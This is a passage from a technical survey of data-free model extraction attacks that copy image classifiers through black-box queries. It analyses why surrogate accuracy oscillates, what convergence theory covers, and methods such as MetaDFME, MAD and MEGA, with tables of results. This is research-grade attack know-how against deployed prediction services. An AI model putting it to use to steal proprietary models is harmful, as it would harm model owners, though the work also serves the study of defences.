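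A separate test added the parts one at a time to a version of DisGUIDE with 12 replay steps, using 17 combinations of dataset and victim and budgets of 25,000 to 2 million queries. The balanced memories raised average accuracy in 11 cases and lowered it in six. Their largest effect was on the MNIST surrogate stuck at 11.35% accuracy, which reached 48.58%. This improvement supports the view that missing classes had caused the failure.

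Adding the generator ensemble to the balanced memories raised accuracy in 14 of the 17 cases. On CIFAR-100 with a 34-layer victim, for example, accuracy rose from 38.99% to 43.00%. The ensemble also involved extra generator training, but in another test that kept the amount of training fixed, going from one generator to four added 6.76 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, accuracy generally rose up to eight generators and dipped slightly at 16.

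The evidence for query selection is weak. Adding it raised accuracy in eight cases and lowered it in nine, and many of the differences were small. Rosenthal and colleagues reasonably point out that results on the larger datasets generally varied less between runs when selection was used. The ensemble is the best-supported part of CaBaGE, and the balanced memories matter most when some classes are nearly absent.

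### Why 100 classes are harder than ten

In Nguyen and colleagues' reruns, DisGUIDE's surrogate reached 81.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 50.21% on CIFAR-100, both with 10 million queries. The CIFAR-100 victim was also less accurate than the CIFAR-10 victim (77.28% compared with 95.55%), but this explains only part of the drop, because the surrogate had 86% of the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 65% on CIFAR-100. For DFME, with 30 million queries, the surrogate's share of the victim's accuracy fell from 62% to 31%.

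One reason is that the same budget has to cover more classes. Even with a perfectly balanced generator, ten million queries provide a million images per class for ten classes but only 100,000 for 100. Batches also become too small to represent every class. A generator that picks classes uniformly at random would miss about eight of 100 classes in an average batch of 256, whereas it would be extremely unlikely to miss any of ten. CaBaGE's quota falls from 25 images per class to two, and its rules for filling gaps choose the remaining 50 images.

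Class imbalance also gets worse. Beetham and colleagues found that Dual Students produced uneven classes on CIFAR-100, and that certain classes were consistently hard to generate across runs. An unlucky start is therefore probably not the cause, so restarting the attack may not help.

Rare classes are a bigger problem with hard labels, which give only the top class. Soft labels also give the surrogate some information about classes that the generator seldom produces. The lack of this information may partly explain why Dual Students barely works on CIFAR-100 with hard labels.

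Extraction can still work well with many classes. CaBaGE's CIFAR-100 surrogate reached 98% of its victim's accuracy with soft labels and 83% with hard labels. The choice of images can matter just as much as the number of classes. Sanyal and colleagues' hard-label surrogate scored 43.56% when the generator started from drawn shapes and 72.83% when it started from CIFAR-10 photographs.

### When the number of classes is unknown

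Most attacks assume the attacker knows how many classes the victim model has. The attacker can count them from the first response if the service returns a probability for every class, but not if it returns only hard labels.

Beetham and colleagues tested an attacker who did not know the number of classes in advance. The attacker numbered classes in the order they first appeared in the victim's predictions and added an output to the surrogates for each new one. Not knowing the number lowered Dual Students' accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than four points.

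CaBaGE uses the same approach in all its hard-label experiments. It gives each new class its own memory and a share of the selected queries. The weight of the class-diversity loss is $4/(10+K)$, where $K$ is the number of classes found so far, so it falls from 0.2 at ten classes to about 0.04 at 100. DisGUIDE uses nearly the same weights but requires the total number of classes from the start. CaBaGE still scored higher on CIFAR-100 with hard labels, so discovering the classes during the attack can't have lowered its score very much.

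Collapse is harder to notice in this setting because the class-diversity loss can balance only the classes the attacker has already found and does not reward finding others. If the generator has reached seven of ten classes and covers them evenly, the entropy is $\log7\approx1.95$, the highest value possible with seven outputs. The surrogate would then look perfectly balanced even though it could not predict three of the victim's classes.

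## Why the surrogate's accuracy oscillates

Nguyen and colleagues reran the DisGUIDE attack on a CIFAR-10 victim with hard labels, testing the surrogate on real photographs every 200 rounds, or about every 51,000 queries. In one run, its accuracy was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million, so an attacker who stopped at the earlier point would have kept a much less accurate copy.

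They probably chose the two points for their contrast. In the same paper, DisGUIDE's accuracy averages 73.40% between 5 and 7.5 million queries, so the drop to 51.43% was unusually deep. But Hong, Huang and Chen (2022) had already noted in *MEGA* that training the two networks in competition makes the surrogate's loss and accuracy oscillate a lot, and that the generator's random inputs make this worse.

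### Choosing a checkpoint without real data

An attacker with labelled photographs could save the surrogate's weights regularly, test each saved copy (a *checkpoint*) and keep the best one. Research on data-free distillation has often reported the accuracy of the best checkpoint. *Robust and Resource-Efficient Data-Free Knowledge Distillation by Generative Pseudo Replay* (2022) objects that someone without training data may also lack the test data needed to identify that checkpoint. It argues that a practical method should make accuracy rise steadily, so that the last checkpoint is the best.

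An extractor has only the victim's answers to generated images, and a closer match with those may just mean that the images have become easier. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, a paper on defences, give a bound that shows how weakly agreement on generated images is tied to agreement on real ones. Let $P$ be the distribution of real images and $P_g$ that of generated ones. Then

$$\Big|\,\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\big[\mathcal L(V(x),S(x))\big]-\mathbb E_{x\sim P_g}\big[\mathcal L(V(x),S(x))\big]\Big|\;\le\;2\rho c\,W_1(P,P_g).$$

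Here $c$ limits how fast either model's output can change as the image changes, and $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change as the outputs change. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance the generated images would have to move to turn into the real ones.

The bound is useless for generated images that look nothing like photographs. Suppose each generated CIFAR-10 image differs from its paired photograph by 0.5 in each of its 3,072 values. The distance between them is $0.5\sqrt{3072}\approx28$. With $\rho=c=1$, the bound is about 55, but a loss that sums the absolute differences between two probability distributions cannot exceed 2. The attacker also can't calculate $W_1$ without real images.

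A better check might be to test each checkpoint on a sample of all the images queried so far. The attacker already has the victim's outputs for these images, so the check would need no new queries, and it would show whether the surrogate had got worse on older images. But it would still measure agreement only on generated images, and Nguyen and colleagues don't test whether such a score rises and falls with accuracy on photographs.

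### Rotation

Two networks trained against each other can circle a solution without ever reaching it. The simplest example has one number for each player:

$$\min_x\max_y\;xy.$$

The solution is $x=y=0$, where neither player can gain by moving alone. If both take gradient steps of size $h$ at the same time, then

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-h\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+h\,x_t .$$

Squaring and adding these gives $x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+h^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2)$. With $h=0.1$, every step multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005. After 100 steps, the players have gone around the solution about one and a half times and are 1.64 times as far from it as when they started.

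Extraction attacks update the networks in turn, which is less harmful than updating them simultaneously. If $y$ moves after $x$ and uses its new value, the quantity $x^2+y^2-hxy$ never changes. Players that start at $x=1$ and $y=0$, a distance of 1 from the solution, then stay between 0.976 and 1.026 from it forever, without converging.

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same behaviour in a one-dimensional GAN. All its real data lie at zero, its generator outputs a single number, and its discriminator multiplies that number by a slope. The discriminator pushes the generator towards zero, and the slope steepens until the generator gets there. Because the slope is then at its steepest, the generator overshoots to the other side, where the process repeats. Giving one network several steps for each step of the other doesn't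 stop the oscillation.

Whether extraction has the same problem depends on the loss and on what the surrogate can represent. Suppose the generator can make only two images, A and B, and that the victim's output is 1 for A and −1 for B. The surrogate is too simple to tell them apart and gives both the same output $s$, between −1 and 1. If the generator makes A with probability $p$, the average absolute error is

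$$p(1-s)+(1-p)(1+s)=1-sq,\qquad q=2p-1 .$$

This is the game $xy$ again, apart from a constant and a sign, so alternating steps circle the solution. With squared error, the loss would be $1-2sq+s^2$. The extra $s^2$ pulls the surrogate towards zero, so small steps spiral inwards. The $\ell_1$ loss keeps the generator's gradient from fading, but it may therefore damp the rotation less than squared error does.

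If the surrogate can match the victim exactly and the loss is smooth, like the KL divergence, an exact match is the best response to every generator. Near that match, changes in the generator no longer alter the direction in which the surrogate should move, so this source of rotation disappears. Real surrogates are presumably somewhere between this case and the previous one. Nguyen and colleagues don't measure how much rotation contributes to the swings they report.

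### Distribution shift and forgetting

Accuracy can also swing when the generator works as intended. Each update to the generator changes the kind of images the surrogate trains on (*distribution shift*). As the surrogate adapts to the new images, it may lose what it learned from older ones (*catastrophic forgetting*).

A small example shows how this works even if the surrogate can match the victim exactly. The surrogate has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, which start at zero, and it outputs $w_1a+w_2b$ for an input $(a,b)$. The generator can make two inputs, A = (1, 0), for which the victim outputs 1, and B = (0.8, 0.6), for which the victim outputs 0. At each stage, the generator picks the input with the larger error, and the surrogate trains on that input alone until the error is gone.

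| Stage | Input used for training | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | A | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | B | 0.64 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 0.51 |
| 4 | B | 0.41 | 0 |

The inputs overlap, so correcting the weights for one also changes the output for the other. If the test set contained only inputs like A, the test error would go from 0 to 0.64, back to 0 and then up to 0.41. The attacker would not see these swings, because every stage ends with a perfect match on the current queries. Training on A and B together would find weights that are correct for both. In this example, the swings get smaller because the generator has only two inputs to choose from. A generator that keeps finding new kinds of image could keep the swings going.

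Do, Le and colleagues (2022) argue in *Momentum Adversarial Distillation* that forgetting is worse for a surrogate trained without real data than for the discriminator in an ordinary GAN, which keeps training on the same set of real images.

The shift in the generator's queries may be larger when there are more classes. If the victim classifies an image with full confidence as the first of three classes, the generator can create disagreement by making the surrogate predict the second or the third. With 1,000 classes, there are 999 wrong predictions, and the generator may jump from one to another in successive updates.

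To measure the shift, Do and colleagues tested students from 50 steps earlier in training on newly generated images. These students differed more from the teacher on the new images than on images from a slowly changing average of the generator's past versions. This fits their explanation, but the test can't show whether the disagreement was larger because the images were new or because they were hard, since the generator's training favours images on which student and teacher disagree. The test also measures what old students have yet to learn rather than what newer students have forgotten.

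Do and colleagues also observed something closer to direct evidence of forgetting. When they lowered the student's learning rate, its loss on stored older images surged, and the loss didn't come back down if the new rate was too small. The loss on newly generated images behaved differently, so a student can evidently get worse on old images without getting worse on current ones. Noisy gradient estimates can't be the cause, because they had exact gradients through the teacher.

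The shift can't simply be removed, because it also brings the surrogate new information. When Do and colleagues trained a student only on images from the slowly changing average, it learned for a while and then suddenly stopped.

Nguyen and colleagues think distribution shift could explain the swings in the surrogate's accuracy in DisGUIDE. Their attack, MetaDFME, aims to reduce the shift, and its surrogate's accuracy is generally steadier. This supports their explanation but doesn't rule out rotation, because a generator that changes less from round to round might also circle less.

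### What convergence theory covers

Several theorems give conditions under which this kind of training settles down. The extraction game breaks at least one important condition of each.

Mescheder and colleagues study GANs whose discriminator is penalized for having a steep slope. In their one-dimensional example, the penalty makes training spiral inward instead of circling. More generally, they prove that both simultaneous and alternating training converge to an equilibrium if the steps are small enough and training starts close to it. They assume that the generator can reproduce the real data exactly, and that the discriminator is strong enough to detect any deviation from that data.

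The equilibrium in this theorem has no counterpart in an extraction attack, because the attack has no real data for its generator to reproduce. The attack also starts from random weights, which are unlikely to be close to any solution. The penalty would be hard to copy too, because its natural equivalent would limit how steeply the disagreement changes with the image, and calculating that requires the victim's gradient. Even for GANs, research on training dynamics has so far focused on what happens near an equilibrium, according to *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025).

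Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, instead let the discriminator learn faster than the generator. If the generator changes slowly enough, the discriminator can keep up. A generator that changes too fast keeps driving the discriminator into new regions before it has used what it learned in the old ones. This is much like the forgetting that Do and colleagues describe. Heusel and colleagues prove that, under five conditions, training converges to a point where neither network can improve by a small change.

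| Condition | Does it hold in extraction? |
|---|---|
| Gradients change smoothly with the weights | No, for networks that use ReLU, a common activation function with a kink at zero |
| Both step sizes shrink towards zero, the generator's faster | No, attacks keep them fixed for long stretches and stop when the budget runs out |
| Errors in the gradients average zero and have limited variance | Roughly, for random batches and forward differences, but not for replay, since stored images come from older generators |
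| The surrogate has a stable resting point for each generator, and the generator then has one too | Doubtful |
| The weights stay within bounds | Probably, if training includes weight decay |

The condition on resting points causes the most serious problem. If the surrogate can always match the victim on the current generator's images, a smooth loss gives every generator a zero gradient. Every generator is then a resting point, and none attracts the others. Heusel and colleagues suggest weight decay to make resting points stable, but here it would only pull the generator's weights towards zero, without helping it find images on which the surrogate and victim disagree. Convergence in the theorem's sense could therefore leave the attacker with a poor surrogate.

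If the two networks learn at similar speeds, theory guarantees even less, according to Heusel and colleagues. Training is only guaranteed to keep returning to a neighbourhood of the solution, and that neighbourhood can be very large. An oscillating surrogate would be consistent with this. Mescheder and colleagues found that using different speeds didn't help in the one-dimensional GAN, so it isn't a sure remedy either.

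### Games with estimated gradients

The theorems about GANs assume that gradients can be calculated. *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2019) analyses games in which one player has to estimate its gradient from function values, like the generator in MAZE and DFME, while the other has exact gradients, like the surrogate. In the paper's method, the two players alternate single steps.

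Their proof requires the loss to be *strongly convex* in the surrogate's weights, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss doesn't have this shape. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs, so any good set of weights has many equally good rearrangements. The proof also requires smooth gradients, which ReLU networks and the $\ell_1$ loss don't have.

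If the conditions did hold, the guarantee would still be limited. Liu and colleagues bound the squared size of a quantity that is zero when neither player's gradient calls for a move. The bound is of the order of

$$\frac1T+\frac1b+\frac dq,$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $b$ the batch size, $d$ the number of values in the estimated gradient and $q$ the number of random directions. Longer training shrinks only the first term. The other two leave the players moving around in a neighbourhood of the solution. In one of the paper's experiments, which crafted adversarial examples, the measured quantity fell at first and then levelled off above the value that exact gradients reached.

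For a CIFAR-10 image, $d/q$ is 3,072 with one direction and 307 with ten. These values suggest that estimation noise could keep the networks moving however long the attack lasts. They can't be used to predict the size of the swings, because the bound leaves out constants and because MAZE and DFME estimate a gradient for the image, not for the generator's weights. Estimation noise can't explain the swings in DisGUIDE, whose generator has exact gradients through the surrogates.

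Also, the guarantee holds only for a step picked at random from the whole run, so an attacker who keeps the final checkpoint cannot rely on it.

The more basic reason these min-max results don't apply to DisGUIDE is that its generator raises the disagreement between the surrogates, not their error against the victim's labels, so there is no single objective that one side raises and the other lowers. Heusel and colleagues' theorem allows each network its own loss, but its other conditions remain a problem.

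Later work on estimated gradients relaxes some of the conditions. Xu, Wang and Wang (2022), in *Zeroth-Order Alternating Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms*, replace the single-bowl requirement with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. For a loss $f(w)$ with lowest value $f^*$, this requires

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla f(w)\|^2\ge\mu\,\big(f(w)-f^*\big)$$

for some fixed $\mu>0$. The loss can then have many lowest points, but its gradient can't vanish anywhere else. This suits neural networks better, and a large surrogate might satisfy it in some regions. A surrogate stuck at a mediocre loss would violate it, though, and the condition has to hold for every generator that appears during training.

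*Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) drops the smoothness requirement, which would allow ReLU networks and the $\ell_1$ loss. It still needs a form of the bowl-shaped condition (concavity, once the signs are reversed), and its query bound grows with the cube of the number of variables. If the only variables were the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the cube would be about 29 billion, while DFME's budget is 20 million queries. Earlier bounds for strongly concave games, listed in *Derivative-free Alternating Projection Algorithms for General Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2021), grow only in proportion to the number of variables, but two neural networks can have millions of variables.

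Better algorithms may not remove the need for many gradient evaluations. *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Gu and Yang, 2026) proves that, for smooth games that are concave for one player, a broad class of methods can need on the order of $\epsilon^{-3}$ exact gradient evaluations to reach a precision of $\epsilon$, or $\epsilon^{-6}$ noisy ones. Halving $\epsilon$ then multiplies the number of evaluations by 8 or 64, respectively. These are worst cases, so a particular attack could need fewer.

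Recent proofs about distillation concern different problems. *Consistent Distribution Matching for Data-Free Diffusion Distillation* (2026) shows that, under regularity conditions, minimising its objective brings a student image generator's output distribution closer to its teacher's. The method trains the student directly against a frozen teacher, without an adversarial generator. *The Distillation Game* (2026) analyses an equilibrium between the party that releases a model and the party that distils it, but keeps the input distribution fixed, which rules out the shift a generator would cause. Hong and colleagues prove convergence for an extraction attack, but their generator and surrogate cooperate, and the proof assumes that each round of training succeeds.

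## Methods that stabilize training

No theorem establishes how to keep the surrogate's accuracy steady, so the available methods are based on experiments. Some try to limit forgetting in the surrogate. Others slow the generator down, and the most drastic stop training the two networks against each other.

### Experience replay

Replay mixes stored images into the surrogate's training, which requires no extra queries. If an update fits the newest images but worsens the surrogate's predictions on older ones, the loss on the replayed images rises and the next steps partly correct the error. Kariyappa and colleagues give a second reason to use replay. Once a surrogate forgets an image, it disagrees with the black-box model on that image again, so the generator is rewarded for producing similar images and the attacker uses more queries to relearn the same information.

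MAZE keeps every labelled image and draws from the whole store at random. It takes ten replay steps for every five steps on new images, so in an attack of $T$ rounds an image from round $t$ returns on average about

$$\sum_{k=t}^{T}\frac{2}{k}\approx 2\ln\frac{T}{t}$$

times. Over 14,650 rounds, an image from round 1,000 comes back about five times, while one from round 14,000 comes back 0.09 times. MAZE therefore replays mostly old images, which came from a generator with little training.

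DisGUIDE uses a circular buffer, in which new images overwrite the oldest ones once it is full. With three replay batches for each new batch, an image is replayed three times on average before it is overwritten, regardless of the buffer's size. The size only determines how far back the replayed images go.

In MAZE, replay raised accuracy by 7.3% on average over four datasets. This doesn't prove that forgetting was the problem, because with replay the surrogate also takes 15 steps per round instead of five. Ten extra steps on the current images might have helped too, but Kariyappa and colleagues don't report that control.

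Rosenthal and colleagues varied DisGUIDE's replay settings on CIFAR-10, with soft labels and 8 million queries. A buffer of 50,000 images covers the last 195 of about 31,000 rounds, and a buffer of 1 million covers the last 3,900. Accuracy stayed between 93.0% and 93.4% across this range, so older images seem to add very little. The benefit of replay in DisGUIDE probably comes from recent images or from more training. Using five replay batches per round instead of three raised accuracy from 93.36% to 93.74%, but lengthened the attack from about 11 hours to 15.2.

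These tests compare final accuracies, measured after DisGUIDE has cut its learning rate twice, to less than a tenth of the starting value. Smaller updates make the surrogate's accuracy more stable by themselves, so the tests provide little evidence about swings earlier in the run. The DisGUIDE run whose accuracy moved between 51% and 74% had a replay buffer of a million images, so replay isn't enough to prevent large swings.

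### A slow-moving copy of the generator

Momentum Adversarial Distillation (MAD), the method of Do and colleagues, recreates old images instead of storing them. It keeps a second generator $\tilde G$ whose weights are a running average of the first one's. After each stage $t$ of generator training, the update is

$$\tilde\theta_t=\alpha\,\tilde\theta_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ are the weights of the ordinary generator $G$ and $\alpha$ is usually 0.95. The current generator then contributes 5% of the average, and the version from 14 stages earlier contributes about half as much. The student trains on images from both generators, with equal weight:

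$$\min_S\;\mathbb E_z\big[\mathcal L(G(z))\big]+\mathbb E_{z'}\big[\mathcal L(\tilde G(z'))\big].$$

If $G$ suddenly starts producing a new kind of image, half of the student's loss still comes from a source that has barely changed. This reduces the effect of the shift on the student without restricting $G$'s search.

Do and colleagues compared MAD with plain adversarial training and with a memory bank, which replays images from a store of 8,192, using the same settings for all three. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs, ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the last two datasets contain scenes and dishes.

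| Dataset | Teacher | Plain adversarial | With memory bank | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65% | 92.38% | 92.09% | 92.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.65% | 62.59% | 61.25% | 64.05% |
| TinyImageNet | 66.47% | 59.75% | 58.66% | 62.32% |
| ImageNet | 56.52% | 41.23% | 43.30% | 45.48% |
| Places365 | 50.80% | 41.84% | 42.38% | 43.67% |
| Food101 | 65.15% | 60.37% | 61.25% | 61.74% |

MAD did best on all six. Its lead on CIFAR-10 is small and could be chance, since the comparison doesn't report the spread between runs, but its gains of 2.6 points on TinyImageNet and 4.3 on ImageNet are less likely to be. Some of the advantage over plain training may come from the additional images at each step, but the memory bank also supplies additional images, and MAD still did better.

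Replaying images from the memory bank lowered accuracy on the three smaller datasets. Do and colleagues attribute this to the drop in the student's learning rate, after which the stored images no longer suited the student. Changing the size of the bank made little difference to accuracy. Replay did help in MAZE, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say why their results disagree.

The momentum $\alpha$ needs tuning. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose as $\alpha$ increased, then dropped at 0.999, where the copy hardly changes. With $\alpha=1$, the copy never moves from its random starting weights, and the student reached only about 50% accuracy. MAD takes about 40% longer to train than the plain method.

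MAD has white-box access to the teacher and computes the generator's gradient through the teacher's weights. On some datasets it also matches the statistics stored in the teacher's batch-normalization layers, which record the typical size of internal signals on the real training data. For the large datasets, it gives the generator a class label along with the noise, and it rewards images that the teacher assigns to that class so that the generator doesn't jump between classes. This also needs the teacher's gradient.

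The averaging itself needs none of this, so an attacker could add a slow copy to DFME or DisGUIDE. But a black-box victim would charge for labeling the copy's images, which a white-box teacher does for free. If the attacker matched every new batch with one from the slow copy, a DFME round would rise from 1,792 queries to 3,072, and a DisGUIDE round would double from 256 to 512. On a fixed budget, DisGUIDE would then run for half as many rounds. Do and colleagues' results can't show whether MAD's gains would persist with fewer rounds, because their queries were free.

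### Selecting images by the teacher's confidence

Training can also succeed with one teacher and fail with another. Shin and Choi (2024), in *Teacher as a Lenient Expert*, trained two MNIST classifiers the same way, to accuracies of 98.9% and 99.2%. Fang and colleagues' adversarial distillation worked on the first and failed completely on the second. DAFL, an older method whose generator makes images that the teacher classifies confidently, also worked only on the first. Its failed student scored about 10% because it put every image into one class.

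Shin and Choi's method, TA-DFKD, keeps the adversarial generator but filters its images. For each image in a batch, it computes the teacher's loss on its own top class, $-\log\max_i V_i(x)$, which is low when the teacher is confident. It fits two Gaussians to these values and keeps the images that more probably belong to the low-loss group. The student trains only on those images, and the generator is rewarded for disagreement between student and teacher only on them. About 60% of images pass the filter early in training, and more than 90% pass near the end.

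The filter removes images that resemble none of the teacher's classes. It doesn't remove images that are hard for the student, because the student may be wrong about an image that the teacher classifies confidently. Shin and Choi also hope the filter limits abrupt shifts in the generated images, though they don't measure them.

Five CIFAR-10 teachers, with accuracies from 91.36% to 95.46%, were each distilled four times. The table gives the lowest and highest gap among these teachers, in percentage points. "Late accuracy" is the average over the last ten epochs, and the peak is the best accuracy in any of the four runs. Generative pseudo replay, from a 2022 paper on making accuracy rise steadily, trains another network to reproduce earlier images.

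| Method | Peak below the teacher's accuracy | Late accuracy below the peak |
|---|---|---|
| DAFL | 1.5 to 5.8 | 2.5 to 19.2 |
| Fang and colleagues | 1.6 to 4.8 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Generative pseudo replay | 1.4 to 8.9 | 0.8 to 4.9 |
| TA-DFKD | 0.3 to 1.3 | 0.2 to 0.8 |

The second column matters more to someone who can't test checkpoints, and TA-DFKD has the smallest gaps in that column. Fang and colleagues' plain adversarial method also ends fairly close to its peak on CIFAR-10, which suggests that opposition between the networks doesn't always cause large late swings when the gradients are exact. Replay with a generative model did poorly in this test, although its late accuracy on CIFAR-100 was second only to TA-DFKD's.

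An ablation on CIFAR-100 supports the filter. A version with every standard loss, including one for confident images, averaged 73.6% over five teachers. Dropping the confidence loss raised the average to 74.5%, and adding the filter raised it to 76.1%.

TA-DFKD is also a white-box method. It uses the teacher's gradient and batch-normalization statistics, and a prediction service exposes neither. An attacker with soft labels could still apply the filter, but would have to query each image before rejecting it, which would waste up to 40% of early queries. An attacker with hard labels can't see the victim's confidence and could use the surrogate's instead, but the surrogate can be confident about images on which the victim's confidence is low.

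### A meta-learned generator

Nguyen and colleagues designed MetaDFME for the hard-label black-box setting. It keeps DisGUIDE's two surrogates, their disagreement as the generator's reward, the class-diversity loss and replay, and changes only how the generator learns. The change is based on meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that a few training steps can adapt to a new task. MetaDFME treats each round, with its current surrogates, as a task.

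A round of MetaDFME works as follows:

1. The attacker copies the generator's weights $\theta$.
2. The copy takes $p$ gradient steps towards images on which the current surrogates disagree and which cover the classes evenly. This gives adapted weights $\theta'$.
3. The original weights move part of the way towards the adapted ones:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\varepsilon(\theta'-\theta).$$

4. The adapted generator makes a batch of images, the victim labels them, and both surrogates train on them.
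5. The surrogates take replay steps, and the attacker discards the adapted copy.

The update in step 3 comes from Reptile, a meta-learning method from 2018. Exact meta-learning would differentiate through all $p$ steps, which requires second derivatives. Reptile avoids computing them by treating the difference $\theta'-\theta$ as if it were a gradient.

This update has the same form as MAD's, since $\theta+\varepsilon(\theta'-\theta)=(1-\varepsilon)\theta+\varepsilon\theta'$. MAD's fast generator continues from its current weights while the slow copy trails behind, whereas MetaDFME restarts the fast generator from the slow weights every round, so it is never more than $p$ small steps away from them. Restarting limits the shift in the fast generator itself, and it adds no queries because the surrogates' images come from that generator alone.

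Nguyen and colleagues compared MetaDFME with their rerun of DisGUIDE. The last two columns show mean accuracy over the final quarter of the budget, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Dataset and queries | Victim | DisGUIDE, final | MetaDFME, final | DisGUIDE, last quarter | MetaDFME, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.2 million | 95.06% | 79.96% | 90.26% | 80.85 ± 1.90% | 90.41 ± 0.17% |
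| SVHN, 2 million | 96.48% | 95.40% | 95.66% | 95.22 ± 0.24% | 95.53 ± 0.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 million | 95.55% | 81.82% | 85.24% | 80.94 ± 0.73% | 82.95 ± 0.35% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 million | 77.28% | 50.21% | 56.42% | 46.47 ± 0.78% | 55.54 ± 0.18% |

On all four datasets, MetaDFME was more accurate and its accuracy varied less over the last quarter of the attack. Mean accuracy over that quarter is a better comparison than final accuracy, which depends on where the attack happens to stop. On CIFAR-10, MetaDFME's last checkpoint was 2.3 points above its mean for the quarter, so its lead shrinks from 3.4 points to 2.0 when means are compared. On CIFAR-100, the lead grows from 6.2 points to 9.1.

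The intervals describe the uncertainty of an average, but an attacker keeps a single checkpoint, so they make both methods look steadier than an attacker would find them. MetaDFME is still clearly more stable than DisGUIDE. There were about 49 tests per quarter on CIFAR-10, so individual checkpoints had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points for MetaDFME and 2.6 for DisGUIDE, if Nguyen and colleagues calculated the intervals in the usual way.

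The result was different in the first quarter on CIFAR-10, where MetaDFME averaged 54.39 ± 5.50% and DisGUIDE 41.90 ± 3.48%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the generator has not yet learned features common to many rounds, so its images change more at this stage. A simpler explanation is that MetaDFME was learning faster. Its accuracy reached about 75% after 2 million queries, and a rapid rise within a quarter widens the spread even if accuracy never falls. In the second quarter, MetaDFME's interval was ± 0.46 and DisGUIDE's ± 2.01.

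The choice of $p$ is less settled. Final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was higher with two inner steps than with one or five, but only about two points higher than with five. The attack took 3.7 hours with one step, 4.4 with two and 6.5 with five. With $p=1$, the difference $\theta'-\theta$ is an ordinary gradient step, so Reptile learns nothing about adaptation. That version finished at 81.00%, close to DisGUIDE's 81.82%. This result points to a benefit from meta-learning, but the accuracy curves for the whole attack were too similar for it to be good evidence.

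Learning rates also affect accuracy. In a shorter test, accuracy was lowest when the inner steps were large and the outer steps small, which lets the copy move far from the weights while they move only slightly toward it.

MetaDFME also may not be better than DisGUIDE at its best. Rosenthal and colleagues reported 87.93% for DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10 with hard labels and only 8 million queries, which is higher than either figure in the rerun. In their setup, the victim's images had the same range of pixel values as the generator's. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately removed this match because they considered it unrealistic. Their comparison is fair within their own setup, but nobody has shown how MetaDFME performs in the earlier one. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear what the common features are and whether every dataset has them.

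### Removing the opposition

If competition causes the swings, an attacker could drop it. Hong and colleagues do this in MEGA, which needs only hard labels. Its generator looks for images about which the surrogate is already confident, by minimising

$$\mathcal L_G=-\log\max_k S_k(G(z)).$$

They reason that a well-trained victim classifies real photographs with high confidence, so other images it classifies with high confidence should make good queries. They use the surrogate in place of the victim because the surrogate's gradient is available.

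MEGA also draws one set of noise vectors at the start and reuses it in every round, whereas MAZE and DFME draw new noise for each batch. In each round, the generator turns the whole set into images, the victim labels them, and the surrogate trains on them repeatedly until its loss stops falling. The generator then trains to raise the surrogate's confidence before the next round.

This arrangement allows a short convergence proof. Let $x_t$ be the image that one noise vector produces after round $t$, and let $\ell(S,x)$ be minus the logarithm of the probability that surrogate $S$ gives to the victim's label for $x$. Then

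$$\ell(S_{t+1},x_{t+1})\;\le\;\ell(S_{t+1},x_t)\;\le\;\ell(S_t,x_t).$$

The right-hand inequality holds because training the surrogate lowers its loss on the current image. The left-hand one holds because the generator then makes the surrogate more confident in the same label. The loss never rises and can't go below zero, so it converges.

The proof assumes that the surrogate matches the victim's label on every current image after training, and that the generator's update makes both models more confident. Hong and colleagues support the first assumption with the surrogate's high training accuracy and the second with plots for four noise vectors on MNIST. The proof also takes for granted that training lowers the loss on each image, but the training objective is only the average loss.

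Even if all this holds, the theorem concerns the loss on the generator's own images. Suppose the surrogate labels every image "frog", and the generator makes only images that the victim also labels "frog". The loss is then close to zero and training has converged, but the surrogate scores 10% on CIFAR-10. MEGA's generator loss has no class-balance term to prevent this.

MEGA's accuracy rose almost without interruption and levelled off after about 200,000 queries on MNIST and 400,000 on Fashion-MNIST. With hard labels it reached 89.43% on MNIST and 52.04% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 68.69% and 33.07% for DaST, a competitive method whose accuracy fluctuated throughout. MEGA still finished well below the victim models, which scored 99.12% and 91.15%. Dual Students, which keeps the competition, reached 80.53% on Fashion-MNIST with hard labels, but it used different networks and 2 million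 queries.

The baselines were also weak. DFME scored only 15.90% on Fashion-MNIST with soft labels when Hong and colleagues reran it, compared with 85.17% in Beetham and colleagues' experiments. For CIFAR-10, Hong and colleagues report how often adversarial examples from the surrogate fooled the victim, but they leave the dataset out of their accuracy comparison. They concede that shallow surrogates trained on synthetic data do poorly on CIFAR-10.

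Zhang, Li and colleagues gave the generator and the surrogate separate objectives in *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2022). They plotted both networks' losses for the older methods DaST and DFME with small query budgets. DaST's losses oscillated sharply while its accuracy stayed near 10%. In DFME, the surrogate's loss stayed near zero and its accuracy stopped improving, which suggests that the generator no longer produced anything the surrogate could learn from.

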